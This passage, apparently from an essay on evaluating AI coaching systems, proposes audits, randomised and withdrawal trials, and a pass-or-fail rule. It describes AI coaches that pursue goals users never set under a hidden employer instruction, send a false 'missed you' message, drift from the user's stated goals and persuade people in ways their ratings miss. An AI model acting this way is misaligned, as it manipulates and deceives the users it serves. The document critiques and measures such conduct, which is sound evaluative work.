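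| APA advisory | Users should understand the limits of AI | Warns against dependence and posing as a professional | Mainly covers use of data |
| Passmore and colleagues | Consent throughout | Autonomy and avoiding harm | "Alignment", without settling with whom |

### A coach that most rules miss

Suppose the employee's company buys the coach for its healthy adult staff and tells the operator that it wants faster replies to clients. The operator adds one instruction, which the staff never see, telling the coach that when a user asks to become more conscientious, it should treat responsiveness as an important part of that. The coach praises the employee for prompt replies and suggests "clearing the inbox" before bed. Every statement it makes is true. She can ignore the suggestions but follows them, and after three months she answers clients at eleven at night and approves of doing so.

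A lawyer might argue that the hidden instruction is deceptive under the AI Act, but would also have to show that it appreciably impaired her decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. The harm may be hard to show, because she sleeps only a little less and feels fine. The state therapy laws probably don't apply, because the coach neither treats her nor claims to. It isn't a medical device in the US, the EU or Britain, because it has nothing to do with illness. Purpose limitation is of little help, because the employer received no personal data. Consumer law might not protect her, because her employer was the customer. If she had bought the app herself after reading that it would help her reach her own goals, she'd have a better claim that the operator misled her.

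A human coach who did this would violate the ICF's requirement to agree on roles with both client and sponsor before starting. The rule applies to software only if a contract includes it, and an employer can add it when buying the coach. The contract could require the operator to show employees every instruction the employer has given about their goals, forbid the operator to add a goal without the employee's agreement, and let employees enforce both terms themselves. Their right to enforce the terms matters because the employer asked for the faster replies and is unlikely to sue over them.

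## Monitoring a released system and reaching a verdict

Employees can enforce a contract like that only if somebody notices when the coach breaks it. After release, user satisfaction is the easiest thing for an operator to measure, and the scores are usually high. But a system can gain influence over its users while their scores stay the same.

### Influence that ratings miss

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with some experience of investing to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants saw real market data with the companies' names removed, along with arguments for and against each company. No ranking was clearly right. Participants then discussed their choice with an AI for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, whatever the participant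 preferred.

The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation separately, with 60 people in each of the four combinations. In one kind, the AI matched its style to the participant's personality. In the other, it tied its arguments to the participant's job, income, household and values, while the evidence and the method of assigning a ranking stayed the same. Matching the style had no reliable effect on decisions, but using personal circumstances did:

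| | Without personal circumstances | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Quality of the AI's replies (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| How right its ranking seemed (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Would come back to it (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |

The last three rows are among seven ratings of the AI, including trust, likeability and intelligence. None of the seven differed detectably between the two versions, so an operator that compared only the ratings would have judged the versions equivalent. People who disagreed most with the AI at the start thought its ranking was less right, yet they moved further towards it. They had further to move, but they were also more likely to change their ranking at all.

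Participants noticed the influence but still changed their minds. Since they noticed it, it is worth asking users about it directly. The experiment had one short session with no real money at stake, and it can't show that anyone's new ranking was worse. A coach is also supposed to influence people. Still, steady ratings can't show that a coach's influence has stayed the same.

Personalisation doesn't always have this effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. Some versions drew on earlier chats or on a long questionnaire, but participants felt no closer to these than to a version that remembered nothing. At first, they were less inclined to take the personalised versions' advice. In every group, though, people became more inclined to take the AI's advice as the days passed, and by the end they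 were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Everyone in the trial used an AI, so it can't show how people would have changed without one. The results still suggest checking users again after months of use, even if the coach hasn't changed.

Reading individual messages won't reveal gradual influence either. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply is acceptable on its own, but over many sessions the replies may make any other explanation harder to consider. Li and colleagues also warn against treating every change in a user as harmful, since advice is often meant to change people. An assessor therefore has to decide in advance which changes would count as bad, and for an AI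 coach the best standard is what the user asked for.

### Checking the goal against a dated record

When coaching starts, the operator should save the user's goal in her own words, with the date and anything she doesn't want changed. Every few months, someone should compare that record with the system's current instructions, its stored notes about her, whatever it learns from, and its recent suggestions.

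Suppose that on 3 March the employee set the goal "Hand in my reports on time without working Sundays." By June, the coach describes her in its notes as wanting to be "organised and responsive". In May, 14 of its 30 suggestions were about answering messages, a goal she never set.

This can happen without anyone intending it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists it as a type of failure, in which an agent adapts to what has accumulated over many exchanges and moves away from the user's current goals. In a related failure, permission given for one purpose gradually extends to others. For example, the employee might let the coach see her calendar so it can find time for the report, and the coach might later start recommending which lunches to cancel.

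She may also have changed her mind, and holding her to what she said in March would be a failure too. Yang treats the ability to revise an earlier direction as part of a user's control over an assistant. The user should therefore be able to add new entries, while the old ones stay in place. Their dates show whether she asked for help with messages before or after the coach began to recommend it. If she asked afterwards, the operator should check whether she would have wanted the help without the coach's encouragement.

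Her employer shouldn't see the record, but an independent assessor can read a random sample with the users' permission.

### Randomising single prompts

A micro-randomised trial can measure the immediate effects of a coach's messages, which a record of the coach's goals doesn't show. The software repeatedly randomises whether each person gets a message. Researchers compare what people do shortly after a message with what they do when they don't get one. Each person can contribute hundreds of comparisons, so the trial needs fewer people than one that randomises each person only once.

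*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial of this kind with 287 people who had high blood pressure. Four times a day, each person had a 25% chance of getting a notification, which was equally likely to be about walking or salt. The trial produced 187,517 decisions about whether to send a notification.

| Notification | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
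|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Steps in the next hour | +1% | −2% to +4% |
| Salt | Low-salt choices recorded in the next day | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Salt | Use of the app in the next hour | +96% | +81% to +110% |
| Salt | Searches for low-salt food in the next hour | +113% | +73% to +153% |

The notifications about salt nearly doubled use of the app but had no detectable effect on what people ate, so a system that learned from app opens would have rated them highly successful.

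Still, the app as a whole reduced salt intake and increased activity compared with monitoring blood pressure alone, though it didn't lower blood pressure. Perhaps the notifications worked slowly, or other parts of the app produced these changes. A micro-randomised trial is good for measuring effects over the next hour or day, but it can't show how six months of prompts affect someone's character.

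Researchers can test several features at once. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a trial for heart patients that randomises activity suggestions twice a day, morning messages once a day and planning prompts once a day. The method also suits chatbots that wait for the user to begin. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), the software randomly chose one of four review activities each time a psychotherapy student finished a practice session.

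The operator of the employee's coach could randomise whether the evening message mentions her inbox. It should measure both whether she finishes the next day's task and whether she works after ten at night, because a trial that measures only the intended effect can't reveal harmful side effects. The software should choose only among methods she has accepted, and should never randomise whether she gets help in a crisis.

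### Taking the app away

To find out whether a change lasts without the coach, an operator has to take the coach away from some users. Comparing people who leave with people who stay isn't enough, because the two groups differ in other ways. In a randomised withdrawal trial, users who have agreed to take part are randomly assigned to keep or lose the coach, and researchers later measure their behaviour without relying on the app.

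Results from other apps show why this needs testing. *Effectiveness of the mHealth intervention 'MyDayPlan' to increase physical activity* describes a study in which people were given a planning app, lost access to it and then got it back. The researchers had expected people to keep planning, and so to walk more than before, for at least a few days without the app, but they found no such effect. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of a Smartphone App for Improving Healthy Lifestyles*, people who used an app diligently for three months then reported more activity, but the gain had disappeared by month 12.

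Health outcomes can also stay better when use falls. In *The usefulness of an application-supported nutritional intervention on non-high-density lipoprotein cholesterol*, the share of one group that logged in weekly fell to almost 20% over the year, yet several measures of blood fats remained better. An assessor therefore can't judge from low use whether a coach has succeeded or failed.

Suppose 1,000 users of the employee's coach agree to a withdrawal trial, and chance assigns 500 to keep it and 500 to lose it. Three months later, 65% of those who kept it still have the habit they wanted, compared with 60% of those who lost it. The gap is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

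√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1 to 11 points. The difference is not significant, so the trial doesn't prove dependence, but the operator can't conclude that there is none. The true loss could be as large as 11 points, which would mean that about one user in nine keeps the habit only while the coach is there.

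The assessor and the operator should agree before the trial on the largest loss they will tolerate. If they choose 10 points, this result fails, because the interval extends beyond 10. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be about 2 to 8 points, and the coach would pass even though the trial had shown some dependence.

### Finding the people who quit

A withdrawal trial includes only people who are still using the coach, so the operator also has to follow those who stopped. People who quit an app may still take part in the study. In *Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of ImpulsePal*, 17 of the 56 people with usage records stopped opening a weight-loss app after the first month, but only six of those 17 had left the trial. The time people spent in the app was unrelated to how much weight they lost. By contrast, *Inventory and Analysis of Controlled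 Trials of Mobile Phone Applications* reports that a trial of one smoking app retained only 7.5% of its participants.

*Living with AI Companions* shows how an analysis can include people who stop using a system. About a year after the first survey, 439 of the 1,182 participants answered a second one, and 108 of them had given up chatbots. The researchers counted their chatbot use as zero instead of dropping them. But nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey.

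The missing answers can matter more than the ones an operator has. Suppose 1,000 people start with the employee's coach, 300 answer a survey at month six, and 240 of those (80%) approve of how they have changed. If all 700 who didn't answer disapprove, approval among starters is 24%. If all 700 approve, it is 94%. The operator will quote 80%, but the survey is compatible with anything in that range.

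Resending the survey to everybody will mostly reach the same willing people. It would be better to choose 100 of the 700 at random and try hard to reach them, with phone calls, payment and an interviewer who doesn't work for the operator. If all 100 answer and 40 approve, the estimate for all starters is (240 + 0.40 × 700) / 1,000 = 52%, give or take about 7 points. The interviews would narrow the range from 70 points to about 14.

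### Whether users still decide for themselves

A user may reach her goal and keep the habit, but become less used to making her own decisions. Two 2026 studies of real conversations with Claude give different impressions of how common this is.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while in 18.2% the AI worked with little or no human input. People mostly handed over tasks such as making slides, and the AI led in only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance. As the stakes rose, fewer people used the AI's answers unchanged. But the share who reworked the answers substantially fell from 60% at the second-highest level of stakes to 52% at the highest, where more people simply asked for explanations.

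In about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for the user to form distorted beliefs or hand decisions over to the AI. The figure was under 1% for conversations on software. This potential was more common when the user seemed vulnerable or dependent on the AI. Some of the most dependent users asked it whether to shower or eat first.

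Both findings can be true, because someone can firmly direct a conversation and still let the AI make the decision. "Write a message that ends it with him, and make it shorter" is a clear instruction, but the person giving it may not have decided whether to end the relationship. Coaching is more like giving lifestyle advice than making slides, so the 8% figure is probably the more relevant warning. Neither study followed the same people over time, so neither can show that anyone's judgement got worse.

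Users' own accounts are also mixed. A participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, felt the need to consult a chatbot before making a decision. But *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that daily chatbot users often felt more in control of their lives, and that this feeling helped keep them using chatbots. The study followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Its researchers say both the feeling and its real effects need study.

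A coach can measure part of this directly. Once a month, it could ask the employee for her own plan before offering one, then record how often she replaces hers with the coach's. Rahman and colleagues recommend comparing against a person's first judgement in this way. If she switched 30% of the time in the first month and 70% in the sixth, but her reports were on time no more often, she would seem to be giving up her own judgement without any benefit.

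### A rule for deciding

Some failures should stop a system whatever its benefits. If an assessor instead scored every finding and added up the points, a deceptive coach could pass by being very effective. Zhao warns of the same problem in medical AI, where a system may trade away a safety rule if its designers express the rule only as a large penalty.

A coach fails outright if any of these is true:

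- It pursues a goal that the user refused or doesn't know about.
- The user can't decline it or leave it without being punished.
- It depends on deceiving her.
- It breaks the law.
- It can't get help to users in a crisis, although it is likely to meet some.

The operator can remove the fault and apply again, but it can't keep the coach running in the meantime by pointing to satisfied users.

The operator can repair other faults while the coach keeps running, as long as users know about them and can protect themselves. Examples are a streak that users can't turn off, a poorly chosen reward or a missing follow-up survey. Each repair needs a deadline and a test, and the coach should stop if the operator misses the deadline.

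The remaining drawbacks are ones a user can reasonably accept, such as irritating reminders, modest results or some continuing dependence. Benefits to her can outweigh these, but benefits to her employer can't, because she is the one who has to live with the drawbacks.

How much evidence to demand depends on how deep the change goes, how vulnerable the users are and how hard the change would be to reverse. The most serious of the three should set the level. If an assessor averaged them, an app that changes a simple habit could face a lower requirement even when its users are vulnerable. A bedtime app for people with bipolar disorder, for example, belongs in the bottom row of this table because lost sleep can trigger mania.

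| Demand | Example | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A bedtime routine for healthy adults | Results from before and after use, with honest claims | Goal records and a yearly survey that includes quitters |
| Medium | Conscientiousness coaching at work | A randomised trial with ratings from other people | All four checks in the first year and after any major change |
| High | Changing someone's values, or coaching minors or people in distress | A randomised trial with similar people and follow-up after access ends | The same checks, a small first release and trained staff on call |

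Developers may object that the bottom row will keep help from the people who need it most. This is a real drawback, which a small supervised release is meant to reduce. But the people in that row are also the least able to notice when something has gone wrong.

### The employer's coach from start to finish

Suppose an assessor now examines the employee's coach, which her company has bought for its staff. The survey and withdrawal results are those worked out above, and the other findings below are also invented. The coach changes a trait in healthy adults who could mostly change back, so the demand is medium.

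The coach's goal disqualifies it. It's good that staff can decline the coach without their managers finding out. But in a random sample of 100 goal records, 38 people now get regular suggestions about answering messages quickly, and only nine of them had asked for that. The cause is an employer instruction that staff can't see. The operator replies that responsiveness is part of conscientiousness, that every suggestion is optional, and that most users like the result. Conscientiousness may well include responsiveness, but 29 people never asked for these suggestions, and the coach itself may have led them to like the result.

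Two of the coach's methods are at fault. When a user has been silent for a week, the chatbot writes that it has missed them. The operator points out that people who come back after this message do better than those who don't, but those who return may have been more motivated already, and the message is false in any case. The false message also disqualifies the coach, even though deleting it would take minutes. The second fault is that users can't turn off the streak, which the operator defends as popular. This is repairable, since the streak could stay popular if users had a switch to turn it off.

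The operator's product team earns a bonus when weekly opens rise. The operator is right that nobody benefits from a coach they never open. That justifies encouraging people to use the coach in the first weeks, but not trying to win back those who have finished. The operator should base the bonus on users reaching their own goals.

The coach learns from star ratings. In a micro-randomised trial, evening prompts increased app opens by 40% and work after ten at night by six minutes, but had no detectable effect on the next day's tasks. The blood-pressure app helped people even though its notifications had no detectable immediate effect on their behaviour, which is a reason to run a longer trial with volunteers. Meanwhile, the operator should turn evening prompts off unless a user asks for them, and stop treating star ratings as proof that a suggestion worked.

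In a randomised trial, the coach made people slightly more organised than a fixed programme with the same exercises did (*d* = 0.2), and colleagues noticed a smaller change. The operator argues, rightly, that a small benefit is worthwhile at a low price. The withdrawal trial couldn't rule out a loss of 11 points. The operator replies that some users may need permanent support, as Luke needs his doctor's text messages. That may be true, but the operator sold them a lasting change, and it must stop promising one until a larger trial supports the claim.

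The operator suggests that people who ignored the survey were just busy. Based on the interviews, about 52% of everyone who started approved of the coach. That figure alone wouldn't be a reason to condemn it, since many people try a self-improvement programme and find that it doesn't suit them. Twelve of the 100 people interviewed had tried to stop checking messages at night, and they need help now.

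The assessor finds no clear breach of the law. Only the operator and the employer can suspend the coach. As they say, this is normal for workplace software, but both gain from faster replies, so an elected staff representative should be given the same power before any relaunch.

The coach is therefore unacceptable as it stands, even with 94% approval, and the operator should suspend it at once. Suspension would take the coach away from people it is helping, and this is the operator's best remaining argument against it. But those people can switch to the fixed programme, which did nearly as well in the trial.

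To relaunch, the operator must remove the hidden instruction and the false message, tell the people affected what happened, and offer to help them change back. Everyone should then choose again whether to use the coach, starting from a fresh goal record. The streak switch and the new settings for evening prompts can follow within a month. The new bonus and a replacement for star ratings can follow within three months. After six months, the assessor should draw another 100 goal records. If the coach is again pursuing goals that people never set, the staff representative should switch it off.
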